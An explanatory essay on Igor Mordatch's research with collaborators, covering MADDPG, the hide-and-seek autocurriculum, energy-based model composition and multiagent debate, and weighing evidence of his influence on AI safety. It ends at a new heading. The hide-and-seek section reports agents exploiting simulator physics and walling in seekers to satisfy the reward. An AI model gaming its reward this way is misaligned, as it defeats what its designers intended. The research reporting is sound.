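# Igor Mordatch's influence through his collaborators: multi-agent learning, composition and debate

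## Mordatch's career and the record of who did what

Igor Mordatch is a machine-learning researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2016 and later at Google. He trained in robotics and computer animation, and he wrote many of his later papers with younger researchers. They include Ryan Lowe, who co-led work on a 2017 method for training several AI systems at once; Bowen Baker, who worked with him on a 2019 experiment in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek; Yilun Du, who worked with him first on models that generate images and then on "debate" between language models; and Wenlong Huang, who used language models to plan robots' actions.

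Lowe and Baker later worked on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Showing that Mordatch influenced safety research through them would require evidence that he worked with them, that particular ideas passed from him to them, and that those ideas changed what safety researchers argue about. Author lists establish that people worked together, but they are much weaker evidence of who had an idea. That evidence has to come from contribution notes, earlier papers and what the people involved have written themselves.

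### From animated characters to Google

Mordatch took his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2015, according to his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp. His thesis, *Automated Discovery and Learning of Complex Movement Behaviors*, dealt with the movements of simulated and real bodies. In 2012 he had published work with Emanuel Todorov and Zoran Popović on using mathematical optimisation to discover complex behaviours. The university's computer science department later reported that, as a postdoctoral researcher with Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, he led work with Darwin, a small humanoid robot. Darwin practised a task in simulation for about an hour, then adjusted its movements on the real floor to avoid slipping.

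In 2016 OpenAI announced that Mordatch was one of several people who would work there "for a more limited period of time", and that he would join the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in September 2017. From 2017 his publications turn towards groups of agents that compete, cooperate or develop a language together. The hide-and-seek paper, released in September 2019, lists him at Google Brain, with a footnote saying that he did the work at OpenAI.

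Mordatch's most recent known affiliation is Google DeepMind. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, September 2025), a robotics paper, lists him there and credits him and Pannag Sanketi with "equal supervision". The team had finished the project in April 2024, but the paper gives its first author's new employer, so the affiliations were probably current at publication. His post in 2026 is unconfirmed.

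### Agents, rewards and self-play

Most of Mordatch's joint work with Lowe and Baker uses reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In a playground game of hide-and-seek, each child is an agent, something that acts. A child who hears footsteps may freeze, run or duck behind a wall, and the child's policy is the rule that turns what the child observes into one of those actions. The reward is the score. For example, every hider could gain a point for each second in which all the hiders are out of sight and lose one for each second in which a seeker can see any of them, with the seekers scored the opposite way.

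In reinforcement learning, the children would start by running about at random and, after each round, do a little more of whatever came before a good score. Nobody tells them where to hide, but after enough rounds they hide well, and they may find places that no adult had thought of. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the same learner, so their skill is close to the learner's own. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained their simulated players this way in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, with a team score of plus or minus one. They wrote that self-play works as a natural curriculum because the opponents are matched in skill.

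The formal version is short. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, define a policy as a function that takes an agent's observation and a possible action and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent takes that action. Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Lowe and his co-authors set γ to 0.95, so a point earned ten steps from now is worth about 0.60 of a point earned at once. An agent trained to maximize this return will accept a small loss now for a larger gain soon, but rewards in the distant future have little effect on its choices.

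A game's rules define its reward, but someone has to design a reward for a robot in a workshop. Mordatch worked on this problem in a 2025 paper with Ghasemipour and colleagues. They took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work, partly to copy the actions and partly to predict how many time steps remained until the robot reached its goal. They used the drop in this prediction as the reward. If the model predicts 30 more steps before an action and 28 after it, the reward is 2; if the robot drops the part and the estimate rises, the reward is negative. When the estimate falls close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. One person could therefore supervise several robots while they practised. On a task of pushing objects around a table, extra practice equal to 10% more robot time raised the success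 rate from 45% to 75%, whereas eight times as many recorded demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

### His role in each collaboration

The clearest record of who did what concerns Mordatch's work with Baker. It is a note on the first page of the hide-and-seek paper by Baker and colleagues. Baker, Bob McGrew and Mordatch conceived the project and guided it throughout. Baker built the first version of the simulated world, the infrastructure and the models, and obtained the first results in which one skill followed another. Ingmar Kanitscheider obtained the first results on tool use. Todor Markov, Yi Wu and Glenn Powell did other specific tasks, including testing transferred skills, comparing other training methods and designing the final environment. The note ends with the statement that Mordatch "provided research supervision and team leadership".

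Mordatch was one of three people behind the idea, and he supervised the work, but the note credits Baker and Kanitscheider with the decisive early experiments. Mordatch had probably been thinking about competition as a source of skill before he and Baker planned hide-and-seek, though other groups had been too. The hide-and-seek team placed its work in a tradition of physical simulations that included a 2018 paper by Trapit Bansal and others, in which agents learned to wrestle and to shoot at goal by competing. Baker was not an author of that paper, but Mordatch was its last author, a position that in machine learning often goes to the senior researcher on a project.

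The evidence is thinner for Lowe. Lowe and colleagues introduced the training method MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Their paper credits Lowe, of McGill University and OpenAI, and Yi Wu, of Berkeley, with equal contribution, and lists Mordatch last. It doesn't say who proposed the method or wrote the code. Mordatch did supply at least part of the experimental setup. The experiments take place in a simulated world that he and Abbeel had built for an earlier paper on how agents develop a language, and Lowe's team adapted it so that agents could have different abilities and conflicting goals. The author list doesn't show whether Mordatch also supplied the method's central idea, and dblp lists no other paper by Lowe and Mordatch.

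In *Research Overview*, a research statement on his website, Du writes that he started working on energy-based models in mid-2018. These models give each possible output a number, called its energy, and low energy means the output is likely. He writes that "Igor and I presented" a way to train them at a larger scale in a 2019 paper. They were its only two authors, so there is little doubt that both did substantial work on it.

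The order of events suggests that the interest in energy-based models passed from Mordatch to Du. Mordatch had a paper of his own, *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models*, in a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations in spring 2018, a few months before Du started. This is the best evidence for the transfer of an idea in any of the four cases, but it is still an inference from dates. Du uses the first person singular for the next step, composition, which means combining separately trained models when they are used. He writes in his research statement that he provided the first experiments on it in the 2019 paper and then extended them. Research statements are meant to present their author's own contribution, so "I" is likely to appear often. Still, nobody else has a better claim to know, and the statement does not support the idea that Du was carrying out Mordatch's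 programme.

Du and Mordatch co-wrote fourteen papers between 2019 and 2025, according to dblp, counting a preprint and its published version as one. These include the 2023 paper on debate between language models, which lists Du as first author and Mordatch as last.

The only evidence of Huang's work with Mordatch is the bibliography. They have six joint papers from 2020 to 2023, and Huang is first author of five. The first two, on controlling differently shaped bodies and on robot hands, list Deepak Pathak last, while the 2022 paper on language models as planners lists Mordatch last. The next three have 17, 22 and 11 authors, and a name in the middle of such a list could reflect almost any amount of work. The papers show a sustained collaboration, but not how often the two met or who proposed what.

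### Why "student" is the wrong word

Du co-wrote papers with Mordatch but was not his student. The Kempner Institute's *Yilun Du* profile lists Leslie Kaelbling, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Joshua Tenenbaum as his doctoral advisers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and gives his earlier position at OpenAI as research fellow. Tenenbaum also co-wrote many of the papers that Du wrote with Mordatch, so those papers do not separate Mordatch's influence from that of a formal adviser.

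Lowe was at McGill, and graduate scholarships from Canada and Samsung supported him while he worked on MADDPG. The hide-and-seek paper lists Baker as a member of OpenAI, so he was a colleague whose project Mordatch supervised. Pathak and Abbeel also co-wrote Huang's early papers with Mordatch. OpenAI and Google do not award doctorates, and co-authorship does not establish which of the three, if any, was Huang's formal adviser.

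Mentoring is looser than doctoral supervision, and Mordatch may well have mentored all four. The phrase "research supervision" in the hide-and-seek note comes closest to documenting it. Du treats Mordatch as a co-author and does not describe any mentoring. The acknowledgements of the MADDPG paper thank other researchers for discussions and comments, as one would expect, since Mordatch was an author. A thesis acknowledgement or an interview could provide a younger researcher's own account of what he learned from Mordatch, which these documents lack.

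### Where the four went next

Lowe became a leading author of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train language models to follow instructions using people's judgements of their answers. He later worked on how to identify human values and align AI with them. Baker moved into safety research at OpenAI. Du was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard and an investigator at its Kempner Institute, which still listed him in September 2026. Huang continued in robotics research.

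Of the four collaborators, the two who went into safety, Baker and Lowe, wrote the least with Mordatch. Baker has two papers with him and Lowe has one. Du has fourteen and Huang has six, and they went into generative models and robotics. If working with Mordatch turned people towards safety, one would expect to see it most in his closest collaborators. Four people are too few for a real test, and they are hardly a random sample of his many co-authors, so this is only weak evidence against a causal link.

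OpenAI itself is also an obvious rival explanation. It introduced Mordatch in the same announcement as Dario Amodei, whom it described as a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. Anyone who worked there in those years could encounter safety research without Mordatch's help. Researchers who already cared about safety may have joined OpenAI for that reason.

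Co-authorship doesn't show who influenced whom. In 2016 Mordatch wrote a paper on transferring robot skills from simulation to reality with Paul Christiano, who became one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the part of safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. The paper is weak evidence that Mordatch led Christiano to alignment, and equally weak evidence that Christiano influenced Mordatch.

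### Mordatch's own words on AI risk

Mordatch's publications reveal little about his views on AI risk. None of the titles that dblp lists for him up to December 2025 names AI risk or alignment as its subject. The nearest are a 2023 paper on how adversarial prompts make language models get simple arithmetic wrong and a 2024 paper on false statements by language models, each with about thirty authors. He may have expressed views in talks, in interviews or on social media, which dblp does not cover. In 2016 OpenAI listed his interests as optimal control and machine learning, with applications to robotics, biomechanics and neuroscience. In the interview remarks that UW CSE reproduced, he discusses how a robot learns not to slip.

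Some of his joint papers touch on questions that safety researchers would recognise. Lowe and colleagues said their work was motivated partly by the need for AI systems that can "productively interact with humans and each other", and pointed out that agents trained by competition must still be able to cooperate, for instance with people. Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that engineers who write reward functions by hand have to keep patching them to prevent unintended outcomes, and judged that this would become unworkable as robots took on more kinds of task. Safety researchers worry about the same failure, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody wanted. Ghasemipour and colleagues treated it as a practical obstacle to training robots and proposed learning the reward from data.

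## Experiments with simulated agents: MADDPG and hide-and-seek

When several agents learn at the same time, each faces an environment that keeps changing because the others' behavior changes. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Suppose two agents have to move a heavy box that shifts only if both push. Early in training, the partner moves at random, so pushing nearly always fails and the first agent learns not to push. Later the partner learns to push, and the same action in the same place now works. This is especially a problem for methods that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, because the old records describe a partner who no longer behaves that way. Mordatch, Lowe, Wu and others published MADDPG in 2017 to try to solve this problem.

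### Why learning in groups is slow

There is a second difficulty, which Lowe and colleagues worked out for a very simple game in their Proposition 1. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, and at first each chooses at random with equal probability. In the version that their proof uses, the team earns a reward of 1 if everyone chooses 1 and nothing otherwise. The agents learn by policy gradient, which means that each agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. After a single round, the step that agent i takes towards choosing 1 is proportional to

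R × (2a_i − 1)

where R is the reward and a_i is the agent's action. If everyone happened to choose 1, this is positive for every agent and they all move in the right direction. In every other case R is 0 and nobody learns anything. The chance that one round points the right way is therefore 0.5 multiplied by itself N times, or 0.5^N. That is 0.25 for two agents and about 0.001 for ten, so ten agents would wait 1,024 rounds on average for the first useful one.

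In the proposition as printed, agents receive a reward for any unanimous choice, whether all 0s or all 1s. The proposition fails in that form because the pulls towards 0 and 1 cancel out at the starting point, so there is no right direction to find. This looks like a mistake in the statement, and it doesn't affect the general point.

### A critic that sees everything

MADDPG extends a single-agent method called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two networks. The policy chooses an action and the critic estimates the return that will follow, so the policy can improve by shifting towards actions that the critic rates more highly. If every agent simply ran its own copy of DDPG, each critic would know only what its own agent saw and did. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent i a centralised critic instead:

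Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N)

Here x typically contains the observations of all N agents, a_1 to a_N are their actions, and the output is agent i's expected return. Each policy uses only its own agent's observation, and the critics are used only in training, so the trained agents can act without sharing what they see. Each agent has its own critic, so two agents can have opposite rewards, which lets the method handle competition as well as cooperation.

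The argument for the centralised critic fits on one line. Let s be the current state of the world, s′ the next state, and π_1 to π_N the agents' policies. Then

P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N, π_1, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N)

Once all the agents' actions are known, what happens next doesn't depend on the policies that produced them. In the box example, the result of one agent's push changes as its partner learns, but the box moves whenever both push, so a record of both actions from early training stays accurate.

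During training, the agents act with some random noise and store what happened. The method then draws a batch of these records and computes a target for each one, which is the reward agent i received plus the discounted value of the next situation, r_i + γQ_i(x′, a′_1, …, a′_N). The next actions come from slowly updated copies of the agents' current policies. The method moves the critic's estimate towards this target, then moves the policy towards actions with a higher estimate. The target still drifts, because the next actions change as the other agents learn. Given every agent's action, the rules of the environment are stationary, but the value of a situation still depends on how all the agents will act from then on.

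The critic does not help in the game in Proposition 1. That game lasts one step, so a perfect critic would just return the reward, and a policy-gradient step would be as uninformative as before. The proposition shows that learning in groups is hard, but the evidence that the critic helps has to come from the experiments.

### Talking and misleading in a flat world

The experiments took place in particle worlds, where agents are discs that move about a flat surface among coloured landmarks, and some can also broadcast symbols. The setting came from Mordatch and Abbeel's earlier paper, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017). They wanted the agents to develop a language whose symbols refer to things in their world and combine into longer messages. Unlike MADDPG, their training method required all agents to follow the same policy and needed a differentiable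 model of the world, meaning one from which it could calculate exactly how a small change in an action would change the outcome.

In the speaker-listener task, the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and sends symbols to the listener. The listener can move and see the landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. The symbols have no meaning at the start. After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG and 13.6% to 24.8% for four other standard methods.

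Lowe and colleagues observed that with the older methods, the listener usually learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. That policy is sensible when the symbols carry no information, but it gives the speaker no reason to improve. If the speaker sends the right symbol and the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker still loses reward. A critic that also takes the listener's action as input can separate the effect of the speaker's symbol from the effect of the listener's mistake.

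In the smallest version of the physical deception task, a team of two agents and an adversary all try to reach one of two landmarks, but only the team observes which one is the target. The team's reward is higher when one of its agents is near the target and lower when the adversary is. Agents trained with MADDPG learned to split up and cover both landmarks. They reached the target in 94.4% of episodes, while an adversary trained the same way reached it in 39.2%; an adversary that picked a landmark at random would be right half the time. The same kind of adversary succeeded in 59.0% of episodes against DDPG agents, one of which tended to head straight for the target, where the adversary could follow it. "Deception" here describes the agents' behaviour. The task doesn't require them to represent what the adversary believes, since covering both landmarks increases their reward whether or not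 they do.

The advantage was smaller when six agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Their average distance from a landmark was 3.345 with MADDPG and 3.350 with DDPG, although the MADDPG agents collided less often.

Amato (2024) wrote in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that MADDPG was no longer widely used but that the field had adopted its ideas extensively, including the centralised critic. Amato credits both MADDPG and COMA, a method that Jakob Foerster and others developed at the same time, with popularising such critics. Lowe and colleagues acknowledged this parallel work and pointed out that COMA used one critic for all agents, whereas their own method allowed agents to have conflicting rewards. The field would probably have developed centralised critics without Lowe or Mordatch, though perhaps later for competitive games.

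### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek project used a critic of this kind. Baker and colleagues found that when the critic received only its own agent's observations, the agents never got past the third of six stages with the same amount of computation.

The game takes place in a three-dimensional physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each game lasts 240 time steps. During the preparation phase, which is the first 40% of the game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, each team scores +1 or −1 at every step. Agents are penalized for straying too far from the play area, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

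| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
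| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before they build | Not reported |

Baker and colleagues called this an autocurriculum, a term they took from Joel Leibo and others for the way competing agents create new problems for one another as they solve old ones. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge and were surprised by box surfing. Agents can apply force to themselves whether or not they are touching the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and grabs it can move itself and the box together.

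The agents needed large-scale training and a varied environment as well as competition. In a separate test of scale, the default model took 132.3 million episodes to reach stage four, somewhat more than the figure in the table, which comes from the team's account of the main runs. At one minute a game, a person would need about 250 years of uninterrupted play to match this, while the computers took 34 hours. The batch size, meaning the amount of play that goes into each update, also had to be large. Halving it from 64,000 short stretches of play to 32,000 did little harm, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. In less varied environments, the agents reached fewer stages. Without walls they reached only four, and with no walls and one agent a side they reached two, with hiders carrying boxes as shields.

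### Skills that stayed in the game

Baker and colleagues used five tests in the same simulator to check whether agents that built forts in hide-and-seek had learned something general about building. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents previously trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher, though by modest margins, on three tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse at counting hidden objects than the agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

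The fifth test was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what hiders do in every game. The hide-and-seek agents ended up no better than agents that started from scratch, and took slightly longer to reach the same level. Agents from stage one, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well on the two building tests as agents from later stages. The researchers thought the skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled with the rest of what the agents had learned. They also acknowledged that the game has a bounded set of strategies and would probably never go beyond the six stages unless something was added to it.

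The agents were very good at finding flaws in the simulator. Besides surfing on boxes, they exploited inaccuracies in its physics, and some hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes. In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the team hoped they would build one large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in, which fully satisfied the reward. Baker and colleagues treated such unwanted behaviour as a problem for future research and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as relevant work.

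### Self-play for language models

Since 2025 several groups have tried self-play on language models, using simple text games instead of boxes and ramps. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning unrelated to the games.

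Their comparison with fixed opponents is most relevant to the autocurriculum. A model that trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its gains levelled off once it had found that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games against its own recent versions, and its reasoning scores rose further, as one would expect if a well-matched opponent keeps a model learning.

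The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Training was also fragile. Liu and colleagues had to judge each result against the average for that game and side, since the player who moves first often has an advantage. Without this correction, the model ended up placing its bets with almost no reasoning, down from about 2,000 characters.

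In later work, self-play accounts for a smaller part of the improvement. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to imitate a larger model's play across 29 families of games, then added self-play. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised the average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play raised it to 64.9%. Across four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points. When they put an imitation stage before the SPIRAL recipe, self-play added 0.2 to 1.9 points. These results suggest that copying a better player can supply much of the benefit, an option the hide-and-seek agents didn't have. They don't refute the larger gain in SPIRAL, because a model that has already improved has less room left to improve. Variety helped, as it did in hide-and-seek. With the amount of play fixed, imitating games from 23 families instead of 4 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

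Researchers still dispute whether skills transfer. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, compared with 50% for the untrained model. On another mathematics test, it scored 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the untrained model. The AMC-23 gap is only two questions out of 40, so it is weak evidence of harm. Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning reinforces card-game habits as readily as general methods like working through every case. They were proposing a rival method, but their concern resembles what happened with the shelters.

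Self-play may mainly make a model more reliable at things it could already do. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied a different form of self-play, in which one model both sets coding problems and solves them. The trained models did better with a few attempts per question, while the original models did better with many, which suggests that the original models could already produce the correct answers. However, the original models' lead was not statistically significant, and the study covered only two small models.

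Progress may not last, either. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play training that often collapses after early gains. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study arguing that training collapses by default when either the filter on training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

Matched opponents have therefore carried over to language models better than open-ended growth has. Hide-and-seek is only one of several precursors to this work. Li and colleagues cite it for the idea of a natural curriculum, alongside earlier research on board games. Liu and colleagues place their method in a line that runs from a 1990s backgammon program through the Go program AlphaGo.

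### From toy worlds to agents in use

Toy worlds are good for finding causes. Baker and colleagues could remove the walls or restrict the critic's view, train again and see which stages no longer appeared. Few people could afford to retrain a large commercial model repeatedly to learn which part of its training produced a habit. A toy world can also prove that something is possible. The team chose the rules of hide-and-seek and a very simple reward, and still failed to predict what the agents would do, so designers of more complicated systems should not be confident that they can predict how their systems will behave.

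Experiments in a toy world can't show how often agents in use exploit their rewards, so researchers have to test those agents to find out. Box surfing depended on one oddity of the simulation, and no real robot could pull itself along on a box like that. The hide-and-seek agents also knew nothing except their game, whereas an agent built on a language model starts with a lot of human knowledge and takes instructions in words. It might exploit fewer loopholes because it better understands what people want, or it might exploit more because it is better at finding them. Skills from hide-and-seek barely transferred to building a shelter in the same simulator, so it would be rash to use them to predict how an office assistant will behave.

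## Experiments with generative and language models: composition and debate

Mordatch's work with Yilun Du began with generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images, movements or text. Most of these models learn everything about their subject in one round of training. With energy-based models, it is easy to train one model for an object's size and another for its position instead, then combine them to generate an image with a chosen size and position.

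### Adding energies multiplies probabilities

An energy-based model turns the energy E(x) of each possible output x into a probability with the formula

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering an output's energy by one unit makes it about 2.7 times as likely. There are far too many possible images for anyone to calculate Z for them, but Z cancels when one compares the probabilities of two images.

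Adding two models' energies multiplies their probabilities, apart from the constant, because

exp(−E₁(x)) × exp(−E₂(x)) = exp(−(E₁(x) + E₂(x)))

Suppose there are only three possible outputs:

| Output | Energy in model 1 | Energy in model 2 | Sum | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 | Probability after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 26% | 26% | 58% |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 71% | 4% | 21% |
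| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4% | 71% | 21% |

The first model gives B the highest probability and the second gives C the highest, but each gives the other's top option a very low probability. Both give A a moderate probability. Adding the energies works like "and", so A comes out as the most likely option. Averaging the probabilities instead would work like "or" and leave B and C ahead, at 37% each.

To generate an image, researchers use Langevin dynamics. They start from random noise and repeat the step

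x_new = x − (λ/2)∇E(x) + noise

Here ∇E(x) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the sample towards lower energy, and λ sets the step size. The noise stops the process from always settling in the nearest low point. To sample from a combined model, one adds the two models' gradients at every step, without training either model further.

### Shapes, faces and coloured blocks

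Energy-based models are difficult to train because each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model itself generates, which requires constant sampling. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) made this practical for larger image collections by storing past samples and starting 95% of new sampling runs from them. Image quality was measured by FID, which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their single model scored 40.6, compared with 65.9 for PixelCNN, an older model that generates images pixel by pixel, and 21.7 for the best generative adversarial network, the dominant type of image generator at the time.

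Their composition experiments were small. They trained separate models for the size, position, rotation and shape of a simple figure, then added the models' energies. The results closely matched the requested images except in shape, because the shape model had learned poorly. In another test, one model was trained on squares of different sizes in the centre and another on only the smallest square in every position. Together the two models produced larger squares away from the centre, with some loss of quality, while a single model trained on both sets did not follow the requested size.

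Shuang Li joined Du and Mordatch for the follow-up. *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models* (Du, Li and Mordatch, 2020) defined operations for "and", "or" and "not" and tested them on faces and on simulated scenes with coloured objects. A model for position alone put the object in the right place 98.4% of the time, and a model for colour alone got the colour right 99.7% of the time. Combining the two lowered accuracy to 80.1% for position and 81.3% for colour, still well above the 15.1% and 34.2% achieved by an earlier method.

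Negation is harder to define. An image that is not red could be anything, including meaningless texture, so they always paired a negation with a positive condition. Asking for a particular position but not a particular colour reduced the share of images with that colour to 9.6%. On faces, they summed the energies for young, female, smiling and wavy-haired and got an FID of 45.3 (lower is better), compared with 64.5 for an adversarial network trained on all four attributes together.

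Separate models also helped to preserve earlier learning. After training on position, then shape, then colour, accuracy on position fell from 90.1% to 78.1% for the energy-based system and from 94.1% to 11.7% for an adversarial network. But the adversarial network was much more accurate on colour, the last attribute learned, at 98.4% against 52.1%.

The formula for "and" is also only approximate. Multiplying the probability of an image given "smiling" by its probability given "young" counts the image's overall probability among all faces twice. Even if the two attributes are independent for any given image, the exact answer requires dividing by that overall probability once. Without the division, the combined model gives too much probability to typical images.

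Both papers credit the combination rule to Geoffrey Hinton, who had proposed such "products of experts" by 1999. Du and colleagues presented their contribution as showing that the idea could produce plausible natural images from independently trained models.

### Did this lead to diffusion models?

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have since become the standard image generators. Du writes in his research statement that the sampling procedure he and Mordatch proposed "led to subsequent development of score-based models" and to modern diffusion models. If he is right, this would be the most influential work Mordatch co-wrote.

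The methods are certainly related. A score-based model learns the score, which is the gradient of log p(x). In an energy-based model the score is −∇E(x), because the normalizing constant Z is the same for every x. A network that outputs the score therefore supplies the gradient needed for a Langevin step. The dates also fit, since Du and Mordatch released their paper in March 2019 and Song and Ermon introduced their score-based model that July, in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. Their model also sampled with Langevin dynamics, but it was trained on data with added noise and needed no sampling during training.

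Later accounts trace the method differently. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) credits Song and Ermon for the noise-based model and a 2011 paper by Pascal Vincent for its training objective. A recent textbook, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), starts with Aapo Hyvärinen's score matching and continues through Vincent to Song and Ermon. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which established the modern form, says diffusion "could have implications" for energy-based models, which suggests influence from diffusion to energy-based models rather than the reverse.

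Langevin sampling was not new either. Du and Mordatch cited earlier uses of it with energy-based models, from 2003 and 2016. They may still have encouraged others by showing that it worked on larger images. Pieter Abbeel, Mordatch's former postdoctoral supervisor, co-wrote the 2020 diffusion paper, which is a possible personal connection. But Du is describing the importance of his own work, and these accounts do not support a claim as strong as "led to". The evidence fits parallel development from shared older ideas at least as well as it fits influence.

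Du has a stronger case for composition in diffusion models. In a 2022 paper, he and others applied the "and" and "not" operations to these models, and he writes that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion have widely adopted both. Mordatch was not an author of that paper, so any influence he had on this practice came through his earlier work with Du.

### Language models that plan for robots

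In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel, Deepak Pathak and Mordatch also combined models, in this case to plan household tasks. They asked one language model to list the steps of each task, but it often produced sensible phrases that matched no action in the simulated home. They used a second language model to find the permitted action closest in meaning to each phrase, then added that action to the prompt before asking for the next step. Many more plans could then run in the simulator, but human ratings showed a trade-off between whether plans could run and whether they were correct.

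This is composition in a loose sense, since one model proposes and another translates. *Grounded Decoding* (2023), by Huang, Mordatch and others, is much closer to the energy-based version. A language model writes one word at a time, and the method scores each candidate for the next word as

probability according to the language model × probability according to the grounded model

The grounded model estimates what suits the robot's surroundings and abilities. Suppose someone asks a robot to clean up a spill. The language model might give "vacuum" 0.6 and "sponge" 0.4, while the grounded model gives them 0.05 and 0.9 because the room has a sponge but no vacuum. The products are 0.03 and 0.36, so the robot chooses the sponge. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding energies, and it has the same weakness. If the grounded model wrongly gives the right word a score near zero, a high score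 from the language model does little to offset it.

### Multiagent debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li, Mordatch and two others tried combining several copies of one language model by having them read one another's answers. Each copy first answered a question alone. The researchers then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer. They repeated this for a set number of rounds, usually with three copies and two rounds.

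In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems, and another gave the correct total, 595. After reading the second answer, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. A round later it agreed on 595.

They tested an early version of ChatGPT on six tasks. The chess-move score is a chess program's rating of the suggested move, and the other figures are percentages.

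| Task | One copy | One copy reviewing its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choosing a chess move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Finding a legal chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | not tested | 45.2 |

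Debate scored highest on all six tasks. In some cases every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which would be impossible by voting on the first answers. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more copies, and with more rounds up to about four. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

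The comparison with voting was weak, though. On school mathematics, debate scored 4 points higher than voting on 100 questions, but each score had a standard error of more than 3 points. Du and colleagues left voting out of the three factual tasks because they said the answers were hard to compare, but MMLU is multiple choice, so they could have counted the votes for each option. Debate also generated more text, since every copy answered again in each round. They acknowledged this drawback, and they found that copies sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer.

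Du calls debate a form of composition. It combines models at the time of use without training a new one, but it doesn't add energies or multiply probabilities. Each copy determines how it uses the others' text, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the combined answer will be plausible to all of them. It also differs from safety debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Du's version has no judge, and its goal is agreement.

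### Is it the debate or the voting?

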